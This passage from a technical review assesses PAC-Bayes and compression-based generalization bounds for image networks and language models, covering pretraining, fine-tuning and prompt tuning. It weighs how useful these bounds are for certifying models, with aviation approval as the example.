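The prior must be independent only of the data used to compute the bound. A developer can split the training set, train a network on the first part, and center the prior on that network's weights. The developer can then train the posterior on both parts, but computes the bound on the second part only. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) used such data-dependent priors and, as Foong and colleagues note, reported much tighter bounds.

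In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) ran the Pérez-Ortiz code on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After pretraining on 20% of the MNIST training images, they got a bound of 2.28% for a network with a test error of 0.82%. On CIFAR-10, they pretrained on 60% or 70% of the images and got a bound of 14.04% for a test error of 11.33%. Both bounds hold at 99% confidence.

These bounds are far better than 46%, but largely because a data-dependent prior turns some of the training data into a test set. The divergences were only 4.7 for MNIST and 1.6 for CIFAR-10, while Dziugaite and Roy's exceeded 5,000. The posterior had hardly moved from the prior, so almost all of the learning took place on the first part of the data. If the divergence were exactly zero, the theorem would reduce to a held-out test bound on the second part, with a small extra term. Bazinet and colleagues saw the same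 effect when they pretrained a network on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and then learned a compressed correction to it on the rest. The best bound came from a correction of about 30 bytes, which improved the network only marginally, if at all.

Lotfi and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), also studied priors that use no data. They restricted training to a small random subspace, so a short list of numbers determined all the weights, then rounded and encoded the list. For MNIST, this reduced the description to 0.38 KB and the bound to 11.55%. They also obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

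On ImageNet, they reduced the size by 87%, to 46.3 KB, but the bound fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%, probably because the compression made the network much less accurate. A network of that size that misclassified only 35% of the training images would have a bound of about 66%. The 94.1% bound implies that the compressed network misclassified roughly three in four.

| Work | Data set | Error when guessing | Certified model | Prior uses data | Bound |
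|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 50% | Network with random weights | No | 16–22% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | 90% | Compressed, with noise | No | 46% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.9% | Compressed, with noise | No | 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 90% | Compressed | No | 11.55% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.9% | Compressed | No | 94.1% |
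| Bazinet and colleagues | MNIST | 90% | Network with random weights | Yes | 2.28% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 90% | Network with random weights | Yes | 14.04% |

### The certified model and the deployed model

None of the bounds in the table applies to the network that ordinary training produced. Some cover a network that draws new weights from $Q$ for every input. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, this randomness raised the test error from less than 2% to more than 3%. It would also be awkward in an aircraft, because the network could give different answers for the same image, and engineers could not reproduce a failure without recording the random draw.

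If an applicant draws the weights once and installs the resulting network, the bound gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits only the average error rate over $Q$. If that average is at most 2%, Markov's inequality still allows up to one draw in ten to have an error rate of 20% or more. The applicant would need a further argument, such as a test of the installed network.

A bound on a compressed network without added noise is easier to use, because the applicant can install the compressed network and may have to shrink it for the aircraft's hardware anyway. But the detector must still meet its performance requirement after compression, and the ImageNet figures suggest that compressing it enough for a good margin can make it too inaccurate to do so.

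Arora and colleagues recognized that their theorem covers only the compressed network. The theorem would extend to the original if the two networks behaved alike on all inputs, not just on the training images, but Arora and colleagues left this to future work. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the bounds to the original network, but this does not by itself turn Arora's estimates into useful error rates.

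### Certifying the unmodified network

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Than and Phan aim to bound the error of a network as trained. Their bound depends on how the input space is divided into regions. Bazinet and colleagues, who propose a competing method, call these bounds vacuous in their original form. They recomputed them with a different choice of regions and got 86.55% for a network on MNIST and 90.58% for one on CIFAR-10, compared with measured test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%. At these values the bound hardly distinguishes an excellent network from random guessing, though a competitor's version may not show the method at its best.

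Bazinet and colleagues' own method uses a surrogate, a second model $h$ that is simple enough to have a good bound. Whenever the target network $f$ makes an error, either $h$ makes an error too or the two models give different answers. Therefore

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr\big[f(x) \ne h(x)\big]$$

A PAC-Bayes or compression bound limits the first term. To limit the second, the applicant runs both models on fresh images, counts the disagreements and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula. This requires no labels and works regardless of how large $f$ is or how it was trained.

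| Bound on the unmodified network (99% confidence) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Than and Phan's method, as recomputed by Bazinet and colleagues | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| *Measured test error of the network* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

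The CIFAR-10 numbers are much higher because the method counts some images twice. An image that the surrogate gets wrong and the target gets right adds to both the surrogate's error and its disagreement with the target. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, 9.11 points more than the target, so the two disagree on at least 9.11% of images and the sum cannot fall below about 24%, however much data the applicant collects. A surrogate is useful only if it is nearly as accurate as the network it stands in for, and a model that accurate is hard to compress.

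The best results in the table come from a surrogate with a held-out test bound, so they need to be compared with testing the target directly. The disagreement sets contained about 10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10. If the applicant had labels for these images and the networks erred at the same rate on them as on the test images, direct testing would give Clopper–Pearson bounds of about 0.7% and 6.4%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, concede the same point about their own surrogate bound for language models: plain Hoeffding would be numerically tighter.

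Surrogates could still help where images are easy to collect and labels are expensive. A camera on a scheduled flight records thousands of runway images, but an expert has to mark the runway in each one by hand. However, labeling 10,000 images is a modest expense in an aircraft certification project and gives a much tighter bound.

The disagreement term may be more useful by itself. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models trained to classify product reviews with versions of them that store each weight in 4 bits. Their best bound on how much the conversion could increase the error rate was about 2 percentage points. An applicant could use such a bound for EASA's check on the converted model, without a generalization bound for either version.

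### Do these bounds explain generalization?

Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that long-standing tools such as PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds already explain why large networks generalize. A large network can represent very complicated solutions, but it can still generalize well if training tends to find simple ones that fit the data. A suitable prior gives simple solutions more weight without excluding complicated ones. The network can still fit random labels, but the resulting model has a far larger penalty in the bound.

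The experiments support this reasoning. Besides the fortyfold difference in divergence between correct and random labels, Zhou and colleagues found that under strong compression, networks lost training accuracy faster the more their training labels had been randomized. They also proved a converse, that a training procedure that tends to overfit cannot on average produce highly compressible models. These results answer the objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that training cannot be choosing from a simple class if it also fits random labels, because training can prefer simple models and still fit random labels.

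The bounds guarantee much more of a network's improvement over guessing on some tasks than on others. In Dziugaite and Roy's best case, the network with random weights reduced the error from 50% for guessing to 3.4%, and the bound guarantees about 73% of that reduction. Zhou and colleagues' pruned ImageNet network reduced the error from 99.9% to 40%, and the bound guarantees about 6% of that reduction. The ImageNet bound improved by only 2.4 points when the description became almost eight times shorter. This is evidence against a reply Wilson could make, that better compression will bring the bound closer to the measured error, as it did for MNIST.

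The bounds also do not explain why training finds models with short descriptions and low training error. They show only that such a model will generalize if training finds one. Dziugaite and Roy left this question open, suggesting that future work examine whether the standard training algorithm tends to end up in regions where small changes to the weights have little effect. Wilson's argument is convincing against the claim that large networks contradict statistical theory, but it is less convincing as a full account of their accuracy and does not give an applicant a tighter bound.

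### Comparison with a test set when data are scarce

PAC-Bayes should compare best with a test set when examples are few, because setting some aside for testing leaves too few to train on. Foong and colleagues examined this case with samples of 30 and 60 examples. They generated simple artificial tasks with one input variable and two classes, and used 80,000 of them to optimize the learning algorithm, the prior and the form of the bound. No applicant could optimize a bound this way, but the experiment shows how tight each kind of bound can get.

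With 40% of the examples reserved for the prior, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than every test bound based on the Chernoff inequality, a common approximation. The exact binomial test bound, with 40% of the examples for training and 60% for testing, was tighter still. Foong and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the general PAC-Bayes theorem. They prove that no bound derived from it can, on average, be tighter than the sharp version above with the $2\sqrt{n}$ term removed. When the posterior equals the prior, the version without that term is the Chernoff test bound, which is looser than the binomial one. For one error in 18 test examples at 90% confidence, for instance, the Chernoff bound is about 24% and the binomial bound about 20%.

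However, holding out a test set left less data for training. At the 40% split, the models with the best certificates had roughly twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes models, which had learned from all the data. A team with very few labeled examples might therefore reasonably prefer the PAC-Bayes model, even though it can prove less about it. But with so little data, neither method can support a strict safety claim. By the zero-failure rule, 60 test examples without an error show only that the risk is below about 5% at 95% confidence, which is fifty times the 0.1% the hypothetical requirement allows.

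## Bounds for pretrained language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The description-length bound looks well suited to pretraining because its penalty shrinks as the data grow, but three obstacles make it hard to apply. The bound requires a loss with an upper limit, which loss in bits per token lacks. It also assumes independent examples, but tokens in a document depend on each other. Finally, language models can have billions of weights, while the networks that researchers had compressed for ImageNet had only millions.

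*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2024) avoids all three problems and gives the first non-vacuous bounds for pretraining.

### Capping the loss

To cap the loss, Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary, a step they call prediction smoothing:

$$p_{\text{smooth}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

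With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, no token has a probability below about one in 500,000, so the loss never exceeds 18.9 bits. Every token keeps at least 90% of its original probability, so smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to any loss. The smoothed loss also cannot fall below 0.15 bits, which leaves an interval of width

$$\Delta = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right) \approx 18.8 \text{ bits}$$

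The margin of the description-length bound is then Δ times as large as for a loss between 0 and 1. A larger α narrows the interval but raises the average loss. Lotfi and colleagues try eight values of α between 0.0001 and 0.5, and encoding their choice adds a few bits to the model's description.

The resulting bound applies to the smoothed model, which is unsuitable for deployment because, with α = 0.1, about one generated token in ten would be picked at random from the whole vocabulary. The bound does not apply to the original model's log loss, because a few tokens with tiny probabilities could raise that loss by any amount. Bounds on top-$k$ error, the share of cases in which the next token is not among the model's $k$ most probable ones, also hold for the original model because smoothing leaves the ranking unchanged.

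### Documents as examples

Because tokens are dependent, Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example, whose loss is its average bits per token. They then have to assume only that the documents are independent. This is more plausible, although news sites that reprint the same agency report violate it. It also makes the sample much smaller. OpenWebText, the public collection of web pages they train on, has more than 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents.

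With ten million documents and a loss interval 17 bits wide, the model's description must fit into about 50 kilobytes for a margin of 2 bits. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights and takes up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 5,000 times as much.

Rounding the weights of a finished model does not compress it nearly enough, so Lotfi and colleagues trained the model in compressed form from the start. Their method, SubLoRA, combines low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with the random-subspace method from their 2022 work on image networks. LoRA writes the change in a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 entries, while two thin matrices of rank 4 have 6,144 in total. SubLoRA then uses a fixed random projection to compute all the entries of the thin matrices from a list of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers. A random seed reproduces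 the starting weights and the projection, so the model's description needs little more than the list, with each number rounded to one of 11 or 17 levels.

The bound also requires the average loss over all training documents, which takes a lot of computation. Lotfi and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 randomly chosen documents and add a second Hoeffding margin of about 0.2 bits at 95% confidence. The estimate is valid even though the model trained on these documents, because the average over the training set is fixed once training ends and the sample is random. Sampling reduced the computation from three days on eight GPUs to 45 minutes on one.

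| Measure | Uniform guessing | Bound with SubLoRA | Bound for ordinarily trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per token | 15.62 | 12.12 | 70.76 |
| Top-1 error | 99.99% | 96.41% | 100% |
| Top-10 error | 99.98% | 77.90% | 100% |
| Top-100 error | 99.80% | 58.34% | 100% |

The SubLoRA bound of 12.12 bits is fairly close to its model's measured validation loss of 10.53 bits, but the model predicts text very poorly. A loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary model, which scored 4.35 bits. One of the SubLoRA model's text samples begins "th he the startedt at its, the a more be power".

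The bounds prove that the compressed model learned some real regularity, but it seems to be little more than how often each token occurs. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within every training sequence, which destroyed all grammar, the bounds on bits per token and top-100 error stayed non-vacuous. The top-1 bound guarantees only 3.6% accuracy, roughly what always predicting "the" would achieve on English text.

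Lotfi and colleagues also applied the method to larger models, with up to 849 million weights. The bounds were between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, and the smallest model had the worst bound even though it had received the most tuning. They conclude that larger models find more compressible solutions, and they reject the claim that such models are merely better at repeating their training data. Unlike VC bounds, these bounds did not get worse with size. But they differ by at most 0.17 bits, the best one belongs to a medium-sized model, and top-1 error shows no trend, so this is weak evidence that larger models do better.

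### From documents to tokens

Later in 2024, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues derived generalization bounds that count tokens instead of documents as data points, without assuming that tokens are independent (*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*).

For the token at position $i$ in a text, $Z_i$ is the model's expected loss if that token were redrawn from the true distribution given the preceding text, minus the model's loss on the token that appeared. $Z_i$ has mean zero whatever the preceding text. The series behaves like a gambler's losses in a fair game, where each stake can depend on earlier results but the expected loss on every bet is zero. The running total of such a series is called a martingale.

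In the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, independence was needed only to split an expectation into $n$ factors. For a martingale, we can remove the factors one at a time, starting with the last token, because its factor obeys the usual limit given everything before it. The result is Azuma's inequality, which has the same form as Hoeffding's. Dividing δ among the models as before gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

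$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big] \;\le\; -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $x_{<i}$ is the context before token $i$. The amount of smoothing can now differ from token to token, so $\hat\Delta$ is a kind of average interval width.

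The effect on the penalty is enormous. A model with seven billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, has a description of 28 billion bits, so $K\ln 2$ is about $1.94 \times 10^{10}$. With the loss rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the penalties for ten million documents and for 15 trillion tokens are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.94\times10^{10}}{2\times10^{7}}} \approx 31 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1.94\times10^{10}}{2\times1.5\times10^{13}}} \approx 0.025$$

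The model and its description are the same in both cases, but a penalty of 31 makes the bound vacuous, while a penalty of 0.025 is about half a bit per token if the loss interval is 20 bits wide.

This improvement comes from bounding a different average. It requires no assumption about how tokens depend on each other, because the martingale argument works for any kind of dependence.

### Which average the token-level bound limits

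The document-level bound limits the expected loss on a new document. The token-level bound limits the expected loss when only the next token is redrawn, averaged over the contexts that occur in the training text. Lotfi and colleagues write that this guarantee holds on contexts seen in training, "but not on data with contexts that are different".

Applying the 0.025 to new documents therefore requires assuming that a model that predicts well in the old contexts does about equally well in new ones, which is much of what a generalization bound was supposed to establish.

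Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the documents are poems whose first few words determine the rest. Redrawing the next token in a training poem then nearly always produces the same token. If a model had memorized the training poems, the average loss that the bound limits would be close to zero, but the model could still fail on every new poem.

Most text is less predictable than this. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B, Meta's openly released model, as a stand-in for the true distribution and found that many contexts leave several plausible next tokens, even hundreds of tokens into a passage. A model that only repeated its training text would do badly when those tokens were redrawn, so a non-vacuous token-level bound shows some generalization. But an aircraft checklist with fixed wording is closer to the poems than to ordinary prose, so the bound shows much less generalization for that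 kind of text.

They also argue that the average is useful because it predicts performance on other tasks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, their estimate of the average had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on standard language tests. This is weak support, because nearly anything that improves with model size would correlate strongly with accuracy across these four models.

Keeping the contexts fixed is the right choice in some applications. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and change individual amino acids, so they want good predictions for the sequences they already have. For a small model trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

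### Results for models with up to 70 billion weights

Counting tokens made extreme compression unnecessary. For the smallest GPT-2, the bound with SubLoRA fell from 12.12 to 10.49 bits, and milder compression reduced it to 7.65. The lowest bound, 7.61 bits, came from rounding the weights of OpenAI's released GPT-2. A sample from this rounded model reads like an ordinary news report.

For the LLaMA2 models, Lotfi and colleagues used public quantized versions, which store each weight in 2, 3 or 4 bits. They computed the bounds at 95% confidence on the 1.2 trillion tokens of Amber, an open training dataset of web pages, code and scientific papers.

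| Model | Bound at 2 bits per weight | Bound at 3 bits | Bound at 4 bits | Top-1 error bound at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 | 47.55% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 | 56.24% |
| *Uniform guessing* | *14.97* | *14.97* | *14.97* | *99.99%* |

(A shorter table in the same paper lists 6.39 bits for LLaMA2-70B, which appears to be the figure for the chat version.)

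The bound for the model with 70 billion weights is non-vacuous, which would have seemed out of reach a few years earlier, but the bounds rank the models in the wrong order. The largest LLaMA2 model has the lowest training loss but the worst bound, because the penalty grows with the square root of the description length. At 2 bits per weight and with an interval of 18 bits, the penalty is about 1.1 bits for the 7B model and 3.6 bits for the 70B model. The bounds for the released GPT-2 models also rose with size, from 7.61 to 10.47 bits. An applicant who chose a model by its bound would therefore pick the smallest one and store its weights as coarsely as possible.

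This bound can be computed even though Meta has not disclosed what text it used to train LLaMA2, because the theorem allows the weights to depend on the Amber text in any way, including not at all. If Meta had used none of that text to train LLaMA2, a held-out test bound would apply, with no complexity penalty. The penalty is needed because the overlap between the training data and the Amber text is unknown.

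Another comparison shows what the 7.6 bits for GPT-2 consist of. Lotfi and colleagues trained versions of the model that see only the last few tokens, and compared them with frequency tables that record which token tends to follow which:

| Tokens of context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, quantized | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Frequency table | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |

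The tables quickly become too big to describe as the context grows, while GPT-2 makes good use of up to four tokens of context. The bound therefore certifies more than word-pair statistics. But extending the context from 4 tokens to 1,024 improves the bound by only 0.3 bits, so it provides hardly any assurance that a model can follow a long document.

Compression can also change what the certified model can reproduce. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on number sequences that followed simple rules and, separately, on random ones. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the model lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the rule-based ones. If this carries over to text, a heavily compressed model would still write grammatically but lose isolated facts, such as the maximum flap speed of a particular aircraft.

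### Variance and compute

Azuma's inequality allows for the largest possible swing in the loss at every token, although actual losses vary much less. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the same average over training contexts but accounts for how much losses actually vary. The true expected loss at each token is unknown, so the paper measures variation around the expected loss calculated as if the model's predicted probabilities were correct.

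They express losses in nats, which use the natural logarithm (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For a model with $N$ weights, $D$ training tokens and $b$ bits per weight, define the complexity as roughly

$$C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

Then, with high probability, the smoothed and quantized model has a token-level risk of at most

$$\hat R + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantization gap}$$

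where $\hat R$ is the original model's training loss, Σ measures the variation in the loss, $\sqrt{2C}$ is the cost of smoothing, and the quantization gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights. In the earlier token-level bound, the main penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{C}$. Here it is proportional to $C$, which is much smaller when there are many tokens per weight.

In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, a model has 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight. The four terms added to the training loss are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, for a total of 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. The training loss is around 2 nats, while guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats.

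The ratio of 20 tokens per weight comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how best to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. At this ratio, $C$ stays the same as models grow, so at 4 bits per weight the two biggest terms add about 2.9 bits at every size. Only the variation and the quantization gap shrink. Finzi and colleagues confirmed this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and public training text, except for the largest model, which they left out because its quantization failed. The claim in their paper's title therefore depends mostly on the decrease in two small terms.

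They have a second argument, based on how much information a model can absorb from its training text. Imagine sending the text to someone who trains an identical copy of the model along the way. Each token costs as many bits as the current model's loss on it, and at the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the cost of sending the text with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the weights:

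$$\text{information in the model} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{D} \big[\text{loss on token } k \text{ when first seen} - \text{loss of the final model on it}\big]$$

For Pythia, this quantity grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. It would fall below the simple count of 4 bits per weight at around 20 billion weights, and beyond that size the bound would keep tightening. This is a plausible explanation of why larger models do not overfit, but it is not yet a certificate. To prove an upper limit on the information in the model, we would need a lower limit on the shortest description of the text given the model, and the final model's loss gives only an estimate. The extrapolation also depends on the loss continuing to follow the Chinchilla curve.

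Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, which tightens the bound. For the model with seven billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, $C$ is about 0.0013. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula then gives a penalty of roughly 0.1 bits plus the quantization gap, instead of the half bit from Azuma's inequality. The bound would then be fairly tight, but it would still cover only contexts from the training data. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting the loss on natural text may matter less than limiting how far the quality of generated text falls short.

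### Counting features instead of weights

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal try to avoid compressing the weights by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer of a language model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They allow at most 64 features at a time, from a dictionary of 24,576 for the smallest GPT-2 and 16,384 for Gemma-2B, an open model from Google. The complexity penalty depends on $P$, the number of features the model uses across a calibration sample, rather than on the number of weights.

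The reported bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2, against 15.62 for guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, against 17.97 for guessing. Both bounds are non-vacuous but weak. The GPT-2 bound consists of about 7.4 bits of measured loss, 7.0 bits of complexity penalty, and smaller amounts for the autoencoder's errors and for features missing from the calibration sample. When the calibration sample is cut from 6,250 sequences to 1,000, more features are missing and the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous.

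The assumptions make this a different kind of result from the other bounds. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fix the language model and the autoencoder before drawing 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens from C4, a public collection of web text. The theorem requires that neither network depends on these sequences, a condition that would fail if Gemma's training text included the same web pages. If the condition holds, the sequences are a test set, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to GPT-2 would give a bound below 8 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also set α to 0.5, so every certified prediction gives half its weight to a uniform guess, and they leave out a small correction for estimating the share of missing features.

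The penalty also doesn't really reflect sparsity. It counts the ways to choose $P$ features from a dictionary of $m$, using the approximation $P\ln(em/P)$. GPT-2 used 24,399 of its 24,576 features, and choosing which ones to keep is the same as choosing which 177 to drop. Counting the ways to drop 177 features reduces the penalty from 7.0 bits to about 1.4 and the bound to about 9.3. If the model used every feature, there would be only one choice and no penalty. So a model that uses nearly every feature gets a better bound than one that uses half, whereas a measure of sparsity should favor the model that uses fewer.

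### Newer results and frontier models

*Requential Coding* (2026) combines Finzi's bound with a shorter description of the model, obtained using self-generated training data. At 20 training tokens per weight, the certified gap on OpenWebText fell to 0.26 nats per token for a model with 247 million weights, while bounds based on quantizing an ordinary model got worse with scale. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because nats per token depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. But the trend suggests that better compression, not just more data, can tighten these bounds.

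The tightness of a bound also depends on the formula used. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several bounds for language models that judge whether other systems' output is safe. A bound named after the statistician Olivier Catoni was tighter than the one Lotfi and colleagues use when both were applied to the same compressed models. This result is for judge models and does not cover pretraining.

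| Work | Certified model | Average over | Guessing | Bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, documents | GPT-2 (124M), SubLoRA | New documents | 15.62 | 12.12 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, tokens | GPT-2 (124M), quantized | Redrawn tokens in old contexts | 15.62 | 7.61 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, tokens | LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits | Redrawn tokens in old contexts | 14.97 | 4.28 |
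| Lotfi and colleagues, tokens | LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits | Redrawn tokens in old contexts | 14.97 | 6.14 |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | GPT-2 (124M) | New 32-token sequences | 15.62 | 14.84 |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Gemma-2B | New 32-token sequences | 17.97 | 13.60 |

All of these bounds belong to the second grade, non-vacuous but too weak for approval. Top-1 error is more comparable to the runway detector's error rate than bits per token is, but it counts a prediction as wrong whenever the original writer chose another word, even if the model's word fits equally well. Even a perfect model of English therefore could not reduce top-1 error to 0.1%.

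Nobody appears to have published a pretraining bound for a current frontier model. Size alone would not make such a bound vacuous. For a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, 4 bits per weight and 15 trillion training tokens, the two main penalty terms in Finzi's bound come to about 4 bits per token. The model's developer could calculate the bound, since it has the weights, the training text and the model's probabilities.

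An outsider usually has neither the weights, which are needed to compute the description length, nor the training text, which is needed to compute the training loss to which the bound adds its penalty. Lotfi and colleagues could substitute the Amber dataset for LLaMA2's training text only because Meta had released the weights. A company that buys access to a closed model over the internet cannot use this workaround, and the supplier may not reveal the probabilities the company needs to measure bits per token.

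If the supplier does reveal them, a held-out test is much easier and gives a tighter bound. With 10,000 independent documents written after the model's training ended, and α = 0.1, the margin at 99% confidence is about 0.3 bits. For the ordinary GPT-2, which has a validation loss of 4.35 bits, the bound would be around 4.8 bits, compared with 12.12 for the SubLoRA model.

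## Bounds for fine-tuning, prompts and reinforcement learning

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then adapt it to follow instructions or solve particular tasks, a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. A company that buys a model can adapt it further in the same ways, or leave the weights unchanged and search for a good prompt, a fixed instruction that precedes every input.

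A post-training set has thousands of examples rather than trillions of tokens, so each bit in the model's description adds far more to the penalty. But the description can also be far shorter, because it only has to cover what post-training changed in the base model. The base model can serve as the prior because it exists before anyone draws the new examples. Its billions of frozen weights add nothing to the penalty, since the decoder already has them.

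This removes much of the difficulty with LM-04 for an applicant that buys its model. The applicant can compute the bound from its own examples if the supplier did not train on them. Otherwise, the prior would depend on the data. The loss is also more useful than bits per token, because the bound limits an error rate when a program can mark each answer right or wrong.

### A budget of 290 bits

Setting the description-length margin equal to a permitted gap ε and solving for the number of bits gives

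$$K = \frac{2n\varepsilon^2 - \ln(1/\delta)}{\ln 2}$$

With 10,000 training prompts and a permitted gap of 0.1, $2n\varepsilon^2$ is 200, so the change can take at most about 290 bits, or 36 bytes. Confidence of 95% uses four of those bits. Each bit requires about 35 examples for a gap of 0.1 and about 3,500 for a gap of 0.01.

The usual ways of adapting a model far exceed this budget. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that even the smallest LoRA adapter for a model with eight billion weights has about three million numbers, which take up 48 million bits at 16 bits each. Changing every weight of a four-billion-weight model, even with only one bit per weight, would require about 140 billion prompts for a gap of 0.1.

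### Prompts as a finite class

A prompt can fit within the budget. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a code that treats all tokens alike needs 15.6 bits per token, so the budget allows 18 tokens. A code based on a language model needs fewer bits for natural wording because the model gives it a higher probability. At the 4.35 bits per token that GPT-2 scored on web text, the budget allows about 65 tokens.

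*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To build a classifier, a developer writes a prompt for each category, and CLIP picks the category whose prompt best fits the image. The search for prompts may try every token at every position, but the number of possible prompts is still finite. The penalty depends on the probability that a language model, LLaMA-7B, assigns to the chosen prompts.

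On ImageNet, handwritten prompts had a test error of 25.6% and a bound of 31.9%. On CIFAR-10, prompts found by automatic search had a test error of 2.8% and a bound of 6.3%. By comparison, the compression bounds for whole ImageNet networks, with priors that used no data, were 93% or higher.

This improvement is possible because the bound takes as given that CLIP can recognize things. It shows only that choosing the prompts caused little overfitting. The bound is valid only if CLIP's developers did not train it on the images used to choose the prompts. Akinwande and colleagues state this condition and concede that it is hard to verify because CLIP's training data are not public.

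Madras and colleagues studied the more common case of tuning a prompt on a few hundred examples. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify online comments as hate speech or not, with 150 to 300 examples from ETHOS, a public data set. An automatic procedure edited the prompt for 200 steps, in most runs to minimize the bound rather than the training error.

Their main addition is an informative prior. Before the language model assigns a probability to a prompt, they give it a short introduction with the prompt's purpose, which is to detect hate speech. Suitable prompts then take fewer bits to describe. The handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" takes 57 bits without the introduction and 39 bits with it.

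| Prompt | Prior | Bits | Training error | Test error | Bound (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Empty | 57 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 81.8% |
| Handwritten | Informative | 39 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| Optimized for accuracy | Informative | 120 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Optimized for the bound | Empty | 64 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73.4% |
| Optimized for the bound | Informative | 25 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

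The bounds in the table assume the same number of examples for every prompt. In the actual runs, the procedure tested weaker prompts on fewer examples, and the first three bounds were above 100%.

The best prompt was "Is this hate speech?" Its error bound of 46.8% is barely better than a coin toss, and Madras and colleagues say it may be too high to be useful. If they had set aside 150 labeled comments and the prompt had misjudged 17 of them, a held-out test bound would have been about 16% at the same confidence. In the table, the longest prompt had the lowest training error but not the lowest test error, which suggests that optimizing for the bound discourages overfitting. However, the differences in test error are within statistical noise.

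They also tried a learned prior. This was a longer introduction, optimized to make successful prompts from an earlier run more probable. The prompt obtained with this prior had a test error of 10.4% and, at equal sample size, a bound of 58.7%. The prior is valid only if the earlier run used separate examples, which the paper does not specify.

### Thirteen trainable numbers

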